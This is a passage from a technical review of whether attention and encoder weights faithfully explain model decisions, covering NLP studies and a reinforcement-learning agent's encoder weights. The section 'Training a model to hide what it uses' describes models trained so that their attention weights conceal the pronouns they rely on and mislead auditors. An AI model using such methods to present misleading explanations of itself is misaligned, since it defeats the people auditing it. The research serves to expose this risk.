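Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the weighted sum, regardless of how earlier layers had transformed the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classification changed. Without the rescaling, the sum would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training.

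"Is Attention Interpretable?" tested models that weight whole sentences by removing either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the decision. When only one did, it was usually removing the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights contained some information about importance.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, in order of weight, until the model's decision about a text changed. If the weights identify what matters, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random order, an order based on the gradient with respect to each weight, and an order based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information across words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

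Without such an encoder, far fewer removals were enough to change the winning class, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better, but multiplying the two often worked better than either. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that none of their removal orders necessarily finds the smallest set of removals. Their test also detects only changes to the winning class, so an item that mainly supports a runner-up looks unimportant.

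### Must a whole model be able to produce the alternative weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the network that computes them. A trained model uses the same parameters to produce its weights for every text, but Jain and Wallace's search chose new weights for each text independently. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the prediction was a single number, so other combinations of weights unsurprisingly gave the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several.

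"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news-classification tasks, and the paper dropped both on the grounds that weights can't explain a model that doesn't need them. Another test trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights varied widely on records classified as not showing diabetes, so finding alternative weights for those records is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

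For the third test, they trained a complete adversarial model with the loss

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in weights)

where both differences are from the original model and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. The remaining test takes the weights from one model and imposes them on a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores for an adversary with λ at 0.001.

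| Model and weights | Film reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.902 | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.879 | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Adversarial recurrent model, its own weights | 0.905 | 0.690 | 0.938 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model, weights from the original | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

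The film-review results support both sides. The adversary classified reviews as well as the original model did, though their attention weights differed by 0.615, where the maximum is 0.69. So a whole model can learn misleading weights, as Jain and Wallace would expect. But the simple model did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, and better with the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the attention weights learned in ordinary training contain meaningful information about the words.

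That conclusion seems right, but it is about the words more than the model. The adversary performed well with weights that were useless to the simple model, presumably because its recurrent encoder had moved information from the informative words to other positions. Weights may therefore help another model without describing how their own model works, or fail to help it while still correctly showing which vectors their own model draws on.

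Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing. They also conceded that the adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of how a model links inputs to outputs. Their defence of attention is strongest for people who want a plausible explanation, because for that purpose it doesn't matter if another explanation exists.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

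Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, started from cases where they knew which words a model needed. They then trained it to keep the weights on those words low, by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of the total attention weight that falls on the forbidden words. With λ at 1, the penalty is 4.6 when a is 0.99 and 0.01 when a is 0.01.

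In one task, models had to classify biographies by gender, and the researchers had assigned the gender labels from the pronouns alone. Without the penalty, a simple model with no mixing encoder put 99.2 per cent of its attention weight on the pronouns and classified every biography correctly. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.8 per cent, but accuracy was still 99.2 per cent. A model that never saw the pronouns reached only 66.8 per cent accuracy, so the penalised model was clearly still using them.

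It did this by making the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset the small weights. When Pruthi and colleagues set those weights to zero, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. A recurrent model still classified over 99 per cent of biographies correctly with the pronouns' weights at zero, because its encoder had already passed the pronouns' information to neighbouring words.

Training could not always hide what a model relied on. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and penalised attention weight on the review, the simple model's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 per cent, no better than guessing. A much larger model, BERT, kept its accuracy of about 90 per cent on the same task.

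Pruthi and colleagues were mainly concerned with audits, where a company might use attention weights as evidence that its model ignores gender. For that purpose, they only needed to show that deception is possible, and in a small human study the altered weights did mislead people. They left open how informative the weights are after ordinary training, but argued that nobody can judge this without knowing what the model was trained to do.

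### Choosing a method to suit the purpose

By 2020, Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had neglected the simpler question of why researchers should use attention weights as explanations at all. Most of the research aimed to tell a model's developer which inputs mattered most for a prediction, and methods such as integrated gradients exist for that purpose. Attention weights are easy to obtain, but a gradient takes only one extra pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients directly.

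Their argument depends on what the explanation is for. They accept that attention may help users with other goals, and that its role inside a model is worth studying. They also acknowledge that removing an input can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and that a list of importance scores can't show how inputs interact.

Bastings and Filippova also describe two findings that limit how far the 2019 results apply. Vashishth and colleagues found that equal weights badly damage a translation model, whereas random weights barely affect text classification, so classifiers may have been a poor test case. Mohankumar and colleagues noticed that recurrent encoders produce very similar vectors for different words. When they trained a model to make the vectors more distinct, removing highly weighted items changed its decisions more easily.

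### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Chaszczewicz described the dispute as ongoing in 2023. Recent work mostly concerns large language models, which have hundreds of attention heads, each with its own set of weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines the influence of a word or sentence as the effect of removing it. Averaging the weights over all heads predicted this effect well for some models and poorly for others.

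They got much better predictions by fitting one coefficient per attention head, using 2,000 examples from which they removed random tokens (words or parts of words) 32 times each. On new texts, the weighted combination of heads was about as accurate as a method that runs many removals on every text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention in a similar way to predict the effect of blocking parts of an image. Attention can therefore help predict influence, but researchers need removal experiments to learn how to interpret it.

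Changing the weights directly has given less encouraging results. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent in several small language models. Two models performed no differently, one showed signs of getting worse and one had mixed results. The average weight rose only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger changes. The researchers also did not check that the weight rose over the longer distances where they looked for an effect.

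The closest parallel to encoder weights is in mixture-of-experts language models, whose routers select and weight a few experts for each word, as *VER* does for each image patch. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested five layers in each of three such models. At 200 positions per layer, it removed the active expert with the highest weight and, separately, the one with the lowest, and compared how much each removal damaged the model's prediction. Removing the higher-weighted expert reliably did more damage in only one of the 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was small (0.23 standard deviations).

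Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by four summary statistics, including how often the router selects an expert and the expert's average weight when selected. None reliably predicted which expert mattered more at a given position. This is a reason to be cautious about Piccoli and colleagues' bar chart of average encoder weights.

The null results partly reflect redundancy. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts hardly affected the prediction on average, so the weights had little effect to predict. In the last layer, the same removal harmed the prediction much more. WSA's weighted sum resembles that last layer in that only a small policy network comes after it. WSA also has no route around the sum, whereas a language model carries information past each layer of experts. WSA's weights may therefore predict the effects of removal better than most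 router weights do, but nobody has published the comparison.

Other studies test what experts do rather than how much their weights matter. Ternovtsii (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, suppressed an expert labelled as geographic, and the probability of geographic words fell by 23 per cent. *RouterInterp* (2026), however, reports that no single concept captures an expert's behaviour, and it instead explains routing with combinations of features. Even a correct label for an expert doesn't show that the size of its weight is a good measure of its importance.

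### How far the findings apply to encoder weights

WSA weights far fewer items than the text models did. If the weights on a 179-word review must sum to one, 178 of them can vary freely, and only one output number has to stay the same. In Breakout, three of the four encoder weights can vary freely, as long as none is negative, but three numbers have to stay the same to preserve all four action probabilities. Unless the embeddings have overlapping effects, even a small change in the weights will alter at least one probability. Jain and Wallace's search should therefore find far fewer exact alternatives in WSA, though it would still find many if only the top-ranked action had to stay the same.

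Jain and Wallace's other test is harder to interpret when there are few items to rank. Four encoders form only six pairs, so τ can take just seven values, and two unrelated rankings without ties agree perfectly on one frame in 24 on average. An analyst would therefore need frames from many separate games.

WSA's frozen encoders also don't exchange information before the agent weights them, so the segmentation encoder can't pass its information to the keypoint embedding the way the recurrent model passed the pronouns' information to neighbouring words. In text models, attention weights agreed best with other measures when the weighted items hadn't exchanged information, and removing highly weighted items also worked best then.

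But the encoders all receive the same frames, so they can duplicate information without exchanging it. Words in a review start out different, whereas three encoders may each encode the ball's position independently. A weight then identifies the right embedding, but other embeddings contain the same information. Serrano and Smith similarly suggested that removing one sentence so rarely changed a decision because several sentences can each be enough to identify a topic.

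The trained adapters are a more serious problem because, in principle, they can make up for a small weight by producing a longer vector. Pruthi and colleagues' simple model learned to combine small weights with long vectors in this way. It had no mixing encoder and scored every word with the same learned parameters, much as WSA scores every encoder with one network. However, the text model had a penalty pushing it towards that solution, and WSA has none. The result shows that WSA's weights could be misleading in this way, but it doesn't show that they usually are.

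Text classifiers also differ from agents in that a classifier's output doesn't change the next text it reads. Suppose an alternative set of weights shifts an agent's action probabilities by 0.01 at every step, the limit Jain and Wallace allowed. Even if the original and altered agents share their random numbers, they can choose the same action at most 99 per cent of the time. The chance that they make identical choices for 100 steps is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and over 1,000 steps it is close to zero, so the two games will almost certainly diverge, though the scores may still be similar. Testing whether the weights matter to the score therefore requires new games, because an experiment on saved frames can only show whether they matter to single actions.

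Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would also work for WSA, and Piccoli and colleagues have in effect run one of them by training agents that average the embeddings. By that test, Ms. Pacman is a much better game than Pong for explaining an agent through its weights. The result for Breakout is less clear, because averaging was tested only with encoders pre-trained on random play, and the plotted agent probably had better encoders or training settings. Nobody has published the adversarial test for WSA, which would train a second agent to choose the same actions with encoder weights as different as possible.

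The main reason to use a language model's attention weights to predict the effects of removing words is to save compute, since a text can contain thousands of words and each removal requires another run of a large network. An agent with four encoders has only 14 ways to remove one, two or three of them. An analyst who has saved the embeddings from a game needs to rerun only the small scoring network and the policy, so testing every combination on every frame would take little compute.

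## What happens when a representation is removed or disturbed?

Piccoli and colleagues have published one removal test of WSA, but they removed the encoders during training, not from a finished agent. They first trained an agent with all four encoders until it reached its best performance. Then, as training continued, they removed the segmentation encoder, KeyNet and the convolutional keypoint encoder, in that order and at regular intervals, leaving only the state representation.

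The agent played equally well without the segmentation encoder and KeyNet, but its performance collapsed without the convolutional keypoint encoder. Piccoli and colleagues report that this encoder had the highest weight and explain the collapse by saying that "the remaining model does not provide useful information".

### Why the collapse is only partial support

The agent could not do without the encoder it weighted most, which appears to support the weights as an explanation. But removing that encoder left only one, so the agent also lost its ability to mix encoders. The remaining encoder's weight was its positive score divided by itself, which is always 1. The scoring network and the context therefore had no effect, and the policy received only the state-representation embedding.

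Removing the convolutional keypoint encoder first, while the other three were still in place, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent still collapsed, the high weight would have corresponded to something the agent needed. If it kept performing, the other encoders could supply the same information, and the agent collapsed in the published run only because no substitute was left. Piccoli and colleagues do not report a run with a different removal order.

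The experiment that adds encoders doesn't fill this gap, because it introduces them in exactly the reverse order, apparently starting with the state representation alone. Both experiments therefore test the same four sets of encoders out of a possible 15. As each encoder was added, the agent slowly spread its weight over all of them "while maintaining optimal performance".

That result does not fit well with the explanation of the collapse. If the agent in the adding experiment already played well with only the state representation, that encoder provides useful information, at least to an agent trained with it from the start. The agent in the removal experiment may have collapsed because it had never learned to use the state representation properly. A low weight slows the training of an encoder's adapter, and the policy had learned to respond to a mixture in which the keypoint features dominated.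 More training might have restored its performance. If instead the agent in the adding experiment played badly until its second encoder was added, the original explanation is much more plausible. Comparing the two agents' scores when each had only the state representation would help distinguish between these explanations.

Training the agent further after a removal also changes what the removal measures. Suppose an agent uses the segmentation encoder for almost every move, loses most of its points when the encoder is removed, and recovers after 100,000 more training steps. It relied heavily on the encoder but could learn to replace it. To measure reliance, an experimenter would test the agent immediately after the removal, with all its parameters fixed.

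Piccoli and colleagues also describe WSA as adapting its weights when encoders are added or removed, but some of this change happens only because the weights are normalized to sum to one. In the earlier example with raw scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, removing the segmentation encoder changes the other weights from 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33, even though every parameter stays the same. The state representation still has three times the weight of the keypoint features. Changes in the ratios between the remaining encoders' weights are therefore a better sign of adaptation than changes in the individual weights.

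### Which encoder was the favourite?

In the published plot of a Breakout game, the segmentation encoder has the highest weight, not the convolutional keypoint encoder. The removal experiment may have used another game. Piccoli and colleagues do not name the game, but they refer to optimal performance, which fits Pong better than Breakout because WSA reaches the maximum score in Pong. The experiment may also have used Breakout with a different training run, in which case which encoder gets the highest weight depends partly on chance.

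A third possibility is that the keypoint encoder had the highest weight only after the segmentation encoder was removed. If the segmentation encoder had the highest weight before the removals began, as it did in the Breakout plot, then the first encoder removed was the one the agent weighted most, and the agent played just as well without it. The experiment would then be evidence against treating a high weight as a sign that the agent needs that encoder. The average weights from before the first removal would show which interpretation is right, so they matter more here than the weights at the end.

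### Disturbing the whole screen

Piccoli and colleagues also disturbed all the representations at once by changing the game's colours. They trained Breakout agents on the normal colours, then used HackAtari, a tool that modifies Atari games, to test them on 25 combinations of paddle and brick colours. The WSA agent averaged about 45 points, compared with about 13 for an end-to-end agent and about 1 for random play. Although the WSA agent scored highest, it still lost most of its ability, since it had reached nearly 300 points in training.

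The WSA agent's average score stayed between 39 and 50 for every choice of colours. An analyst can't tell from these scores which encoder failed, because a new colour can affect every encoder's output. The analyst could use the weights to investigate by running the same frame through the agent in normal and altered colours, measuring how far each embedding moves, and checking whether the scoring network reduces the weight of the embeddings that move most. If an encoder kept a high weight after its output had become misleading, the weight would reflect what had worked in training rather than how reliable the encoder was on that frame.

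### Planting a useful policy among useless ones

A cleaner experiment would start with parts whose usefulness the researchers already know. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes such an experiment on CompoNet, an agent that learns a series of tasks, adding a new module for each and freezing the old ones. Although CompoNet weights whole policies rather than encoders, it uses softmax attention, and its designers could choose what the older modules contained.

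Each new module has three parts. An output head forms a proposal by taking a weighted sum of the earlier policies' action probabilities. An input head uses its own attention weights to gather information from the earlier policies and the proposal. An internal policy uses this information and the current state to produce a correction, which the module adds to the proposal to get its final output.

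The researchers trained a module on a variant of Space Invaders with five earlier policies available. One had already learned this same task, and the other four produced new random action probabilities at every step. The output head soon gave most of its weight to the useful policy, and the agent learned much faster than one that started from scratch. In a later test, an agent with one useful policy and 511 random ones still learned faster than an agent with no earlier policies.

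The researchers then measured how often different parts of the module preferred the same action. Early in training, the final output matched the proposal and the internal policy had little influence. Later, the internal policy learned to imitate the proposal, so the module had two sources for the same choice. The useful policy kept its high weight even though the module apparently no longer needed to rely on it.

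This last step is an inference, because the researchers never removed the useful policy after the internal policy had learned to imitate it. The imitation might depend on the useful policy, since the input head also attended to it. Cutting the useful policy off from only the output head would show whether the internal policy could act without the proposal, and cutting it off from both heads would show whether the internal policy could act alone.

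In three further variants, the same pattern of attention relates to behaviour in different ways. In two of them, the researchers shifted every earlier policy's action probabilities by one place, so that a 0.9 probability of firing became a 0.9 probability of doing nothing. The useful policy still carried information about the task, but the agent could no longer succeed by copying it. In the third variant, on another Space Invaders task, all five earlier policies were random.

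| Earlier policies | Output head's attention | What came to determine the action | Learning compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One useful, four random | Mostly on the useful one | Proposal, with internal policy agreeing | Much better |
| The same, shifted | On the useful one | Internal policy | Much better |
| The same, shifted, no input head | On the useful one | Mainly internal policy | About the same |
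| Five random | Equal | Internal policy | About the same or slightly better |

The row without an input head is the strongest evidence against treating a policy's weight as a measure of how much it helps the agent. The output head put most of its weight on the useful policy, yet the agent learned no better than one with no earlier policies. With an input head, the agent did benefit from the useful policy, but not through the route whose weight favoured that policy. The output head probably gave more weight to the shifted policy because a consistent error is easier to correct than random noise.

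Equal weights can mislead too. In the last row each random policy has a weight of 0.2, but after a few training steps the internal policy overrides the proposal completely, so the agent's reliance on all five is close to zero. Softmax weights have to sum to one, so the output head had no way to reject every policy. Equal weights may even have been the best available choice. If each random policy adds independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the proposal has variance

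σ²(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄² + w₅²)

which is σ² when one policy has all the weight and only σ²/5 when the weights are equal. WSA's weights also have a fixed total, as long as no score is negative. Even weights in a WSA plot could therefore mean that all the encoders matter or that none of them does.

The researchers also trained CompoNet without an output head from the start. This made little difference to the scores in Space Invaders, but in Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road, it did considerably worse on every task after the first. They suspect that reusing old policies matters more in Freeway because the agent gets a reward only when the chicken reaches the other side. How much an agent needs the same part can therefore depend on the game.

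### Adding noise instead of removing a part

Removing a representation is a drastic change, and a smaller disturbance can reveal more about how a network normally works. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz et al., 2016) introduces two measures based on small disturbances, for agents that learn one game after another. Each new game gets its own network, called a column, which can use the layers of the earlier, frozen columns. The agent doesn't give each column a weight that could be plotted over a game, so the researchers needed another way to find out which columns it used.

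Their slower measure adds random noise to one layer of one column, with new noise at every step, and records the average score over ten games. They scale the noise to the normal variation of each feature, so that features with large numbers don't look important just because of their size. They then find the noise variance σₖ² that halves the score when they add it to column k. A column that can tolerate little noise is one that the agent relies on heavily, so the measure, average perturbation sensitivity (APS), uses the inverse of the variance:

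APSₖ = (1/σₖ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

If the score halves at a noise variance of 0.5 in the old column and at a variance of 2 in the new column, the inverse variances are 2 and 0.5. The old column's share is then 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

The faster measure needs no noise. It calculates how strongly the probability of the agent's actions responds to a tiny change in a feature h, again scaled by the feature's normal variation:

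F = average of (∂ log π(a|s) / ∂h)²

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the average is over the states and actions that occur when the trained agent plays. F is a form of Fisher information, which measures how much a probability distribution changes with a parameter. A column's average Fisher sensitivity (AFS) is its F divided by the total F over all columns.

Rusu and colleagues tried both measures on altered versions of Pong and got very similar results. An agent that learned ordinary Pong and then a mirrored version reused the old column's two convolutional layers, which detect visual features, but had to relearn most of the next layer because the ball and paddle were in different places. For a zoomed version, it reused only the first convolutional layer. When the new version had noise on the screen, the agent relearned some of the early visual features, but an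 agent that went from noisy Pong to the ordinary game could reuse all of those features.

These differences fit the way each version of the game differs from the last, which is some evidence that the measures capture real reliance. But an agent can rely on old features without benefiting from them. Across 72 agents that learned other Atari games with three columns, the worst results came from agents that depended completely on the old columns' visual features, while the agents that gained most combined old features with new ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may help an agent reach a mediocre strategy quickly, after which it stops improving.

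The Fisher measure would be easy to apply to WSA. If the encoder weights stay fixed, a change in one number of embedding i reaches the combined representation multiplied by wᵢ. Let dᵢ be the normal variation of that number and g the response of log π to the matching number in the combined representation. The sensitivity is then

Fᵢ = average of (wᵢ dᵢ g)²

On a single frame, g is the same for every encoder, so the comparison depends on the weights and how much the embeddings vary. If two encoders had weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and their embeddings varied equally, they would account for 80 and 20 per cent of the sensitivity. If the second embedding varied three times as much as the first, its share would rise to 69 per cent despite its smaller weight. This calculation leaves out the embedding's influence on the weights, which an analyst can include by also calculating the gradient through the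 scoring network.

Adding noise to an encoder can also lead to a different conclusion than removing it. Suppose two encoders produce identical embeddings and each has a weight of 0.5. Noise in either one reaches the policy at half strength, so both have some sensitivity. If the agent loses one encoder and the other's weight rises to 1, the combined representation is unchanged. Removal therefore shows that the agent could manage with either encoder, even though the noise test shows that it is currently using both.

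### Masking every combination of encoders

The best evidence on how common such duplication is among pre-trained encoders comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied language models that use several pre-trained image encoders to answer questions about images. They masked every possible subset of the encoders by replacing those encoders' outputs with zeros. These models are not agents learning from reward, and the study doesn't test encoder weights like WSA's.

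They summarise the importance of encoder i as its conditional utilization rate, the share of the model's accuracy that disappears with it:

uᵢ = (accuracy with all encoders − accuracy without encoder i) / accuracy with all encoders

The model Eagle-X4 8B Plus scored 71.9 on reading text and charts, but only 5.2 without its EVA-02 encoder, which gives that encoder a rate of about 0.93. The rate is negative when removing a representation improves performance. Cambrian-1 8B scored 56.7 on tasks that require close attention to visual detail, but 65.8 after the researchers masked SigLIP, one of its four encoders, which gives SigLIP a rate of −0.16. Presumably the model had combined SigLIP badly with the other encoders.

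Encoders were often redundant. A model with five encoders kept 96 per cent of its overall performance when all but two were masked. Wang and colleagues trained another version with only two encoders from the start, and it reached 94 per cent. This small difference suggests that the extra encoders may have helped slightly during training, even though the finished model hardly used them.

WSA may not have the same level of redundancy. The image encoders in these models learned from large, overlapping collections of pictures, while WSA's encoders learned from one game but with different training tasks. Wang and colleagues also excluded models that, like WSA, change how much they use each encoder from one input to the next, because this would make the utilization rate unstable. An encoder that is essential on one frame in ten could have a low average rate over a game, so the test has to work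 frame by frame for WSA.

### A test for every time step

On a given frame, let π(a) be the probability that the intact agent assigns to action a, and let π₋ᵢ(a) be the probability it assigns when an analyst blanks encoder i. The agent's reliance on encoder i for its choice on that frame can then be defined as

Dᵢ = ½ × (sum over all actions of |π(a) − π₋ᵢ(a)|)

D is 0 if the probabilities don't change and 1 if the two versions of the agent would never choose the same action. Suppose a Breakout agent gives probabilities of 0.05 to doing nothing, 0.05 to firing, 0.70 to moving right and 0.20 to moving left. Blanking the segmentation encoder changes these to 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. The absolute differences add up to 0.8, and D is half of that, 0.4.

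An analyst can calculate D for every frame of a recorded game and plot each encoder's D over its weight curve. If the late rise in the segmentation weight in Breakout reflects greater reliance, D for that encoder should rise at about the same point. The analyst can make the same calculation for the value estimate. If blanking the encoder late in the game changed the predicted reward a lot but the action probabilities very little, the higher weight would mainly help the agent predict its score.

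The analyst could also run this test on the context by replacing it with its average over many frames, recalculating the weights and comparing the action probabilities.

Anyone who runs this test has to choose what replaces the blanked encoder's output. Zeros are the obvious choice, but a network may never have received them during training. Wang and colleagues left only EVA-02 active in Eagle-X4 and compared zeros with average values as replacements for the other encoders' outputs, using a test of reading text in images.

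| What replaced the other three encoders | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all encoders active) | 66.3 |
| Average values | 66.0 |
| Zeros | 10.7 |

Wang and colleagues take the result with averages as further evidence of redundancy and describe zeros as the stricter test. But much of the damage from zeros may have come from giving the model an input it couldn't handle, rather than from losing information about the image. The averages may also have preserved some information if the researchers averaged over the features of each image rather than over many images.

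For WSA, replacing an embedding with zeros removes its whole contribution wᵢEᵢ, while replacing it with an average over many frames removes only the part specific to the current frame, wᵢ(Eᵢ − average of Eᵢ). If an embedding is always close to (10, 0), zeros could change the agent's actions completely, while the average would hardly change them. The average is the better choice for testing a claim such as "the agent is using this encoder to follow the ball", because only the varying part of the embedding can contain information about where the ball is. But an average embedding may be unlike any real one. Using the embedding from another frame avoids that problem, though it can give the agent the wrong position for the ball. If two or three of these replacements give similar curves, the result probably doesn't depend on which one is used.

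The analyst must also decide what happens to the other weights. In the earlier example with two numbers per embedding, the combined representation was (1.3, 0.8). Suppose the first number is the score for moving right, the second is the score for moving left, and softmax turns them into probabilities. After removing the segmentation embedding, the analyst can keep the other weights as they were, rescale them to sum to one, or replace the embedding with zeros and let the scoring network recalculate all the weights. In the last case, the network still gives the zeroed embedding a raw score, assumed here to be 0.6.

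| Treatment | Combined representation | Probability of moving right | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | (1.30, 0.80) | 0.622 | |
| Keep the other weights | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.525 | 0.097 |
| Rescale the other weights | (0.83, 0.67) | 0.542 | 0.081 |
| Recalculate with zeros | (0.63, 0.50) | 0.531 | 0.091 |

The three altered representations point in the same direction and differ only in length, because they contain the same three embeddings in the same proportions. A simple policy with no constant terms would therefore favour the same action under all three treatments, and only the agent's confidence would differ. A deeper policy could also favour different actions. Rescaling comes closest to what happened in WSA's own removal experiment and keeps the length of the combined representation nearer to normal. Keeping the weights isolates the embedding's direct contribution.

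Rescaling can also handle overlap better than leaving the other weights unchanged. In the earlier example of three encoders with embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), suppose the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Removing the third encoder and rescaling leaves the combined representation at (1, 1), so D is zero, as it should be for an encoder the agent can replace. Without rescaling, the representation would be halved, which could make the same encoder look important. With a fourth encoder, as in WSA, rescaling would also raise that encoder's share, so D would not generally be zero. Rescaling is impossible when the removed encoder had all the weight, because the remaining weights are all zero.

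### When encoders can replace each other

Blanking one encoder at a time has a weakness that neither of these decisions can fix. If two encoders both supply the ball's position, the agent can lose either one without any effect, so it appears to rely on neither. Two of Eagle-X4's encoders, Pix2Struct and ConvNext, partly substitute for each other in this way. In the scores that Wang and colleagues publish for every combination of encoders, Eagle-X4's result for reading text and charts fell from 71.9 to 71.0 without Pix2Struct and to 52.9 without ConvNext. Without both, it fell to 10.2, a loss of 61.8 points, compared with 20.0 for the two separate losses combined.

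Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, deal with this by considering every combination. Imagine adding the encoders one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the result improves when encoder i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average improvement. With n encoders and v(S) for the result when only the set S is active, the formula is

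φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of encoders in S. For four encoders there are 24 orders but only 16 sets, and the fractions are 1/4 when S has zero or three members and 1/12 when it has one or two. WSA's removal experiment follows just one of the 24 orders, and in that order the convolutional keypoint encoder gets the credit for anything that KeyNet or the segmentation encoder could have supplied in its place.

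Applying the formula to the 16 published scores for Eagle-X4 on text and charts gives the following values.

| Encoder | Points lost when only this encoder is masked | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 66.8 | 44.6 |
| ConvNext | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Pix2Struct | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| CLIP | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Sum | 86.7 | 66.6 |

Pix2Struct seems to add almost nothing when the other encoders are present, but its Shapley value gives it some credit for what it can do without ConvNext. Unlike the separate losses, the Shapley values add up to exactly the difference between the score with all four encoders and the score with none (71.9 − 5.3). But they were computed by masking with zeros, and the comparison with masking with average values suggests that another replacement could produce very different Shapley values.

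For a single frame of Breakout, v(S) could be the probability that the agent, with only the encoders in S active, assigns to the action that is most probable with all four active. An encoder that shifted probability toward other actions would then have a negative value. The analyst would need to replace the removed encoders' embeddings with average embeddings, because rescaling gives no defined result when every encoder is removed. Many of the 16 sets would also produce inputs unlike those in the policy's training, which used all four encoders.

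Even a correct Shapley value leaves out something important, because quite different situations can produce the same value. In the table below, two encoders supply everything the agent needs to make a choice, and 1 stands for the full result.

| Relationship | Result with either one alone | Result with both | Loss from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
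| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An analyst who reports Shapley values also needs to report the loss from removing each encoder alone, so that readers can tell whether two encoders contribute different or redundant information.

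## Can a weight be read as the agent's reason?

An encoder's weight doesn't specify what information the policy uses or what purpose that information serves, even if the encoder makes a large contribution and the agent plays badly without it. In Piccoli and colleagues' Breakout plot, the segmentation encoder has the highest weight, which they tentatively read as roughly meaning that the agent is tracking the ball. That reading names both the information and its purpose, so it goes beyond what the weight shows. Similarly, knowing that someone trusts the national forecast most doesn't tell us whether they took an umbrella because it predicted rain or despite its prediction of a dry day.

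### What an encoder's name describes

An encoder's name describes its training task. The video object segmentation encoder learned to mark whatever moves between two frames, and in Breakout both the paddle and the ball move. The agent needs both positions to decide which way to move. It could take the paddle's position from the segmentation masks and the ball's from the keypoint features, or the other way round, and the plot of weights might look the same. The masks also cover the whole screen, so their values over the wall may change as bricks disappear. The adapter's training does not favour moving objects over anything else in the masks.

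An analyst could train a classifier to predict the ball's position from the adapter's output, as Anand and colleagues did with the raw output of the state-representation encoder. Accurate predictions would show that the information is available to the policy, but the policy might not use it. In Breakout, accurate predictions could also overstate what is available, because a skilled agent keeps its paddle close to where the ball will land, and a classifier could predict the ball's horizontal position from the paddle's. The analyst would have to check the predictions on frames where the two horizontal positions are far apart.

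### Good scores from random features

If an encoder is useful because of what it learned in pre-training, an encoder that learned nothing should be much less useful. *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings* (2021) describes a randomly initialised encoder as ineffective. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained quite different results in Breakout with PPO agents whose encoders had frozen random parameters. Norton trained only the layers after the encoder, and three agents averaged 221, 303 and 351 points.

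The best of these matches the 346 points of the WSA agent with retrained encoders, although Norton's agents trained for 400 to 853 million frames, far longer than WSA's 10 million steps. Random filters still respond differently to different ball positions, and the trained layers can learn which combinations of responses matter. Norton confirmed that the agents used these features. Only 19 to 26 of the 64 units in the first trained layer were active, and switching them off cut the score to about 2.

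The scores are much less impressive when the game is less predictable. With "sticky actions", the game repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25 at each step, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

| Encoder | Sticky actions in training | Score without sticky actions | Score with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen and random, three agents | None | 221 to 351 | 26 to 130 |
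| Frozen and random, three runs | Introduced gradually | | 49 to 63 |
| Trained with the policy, one agent | Throughout | 388 | 298 |

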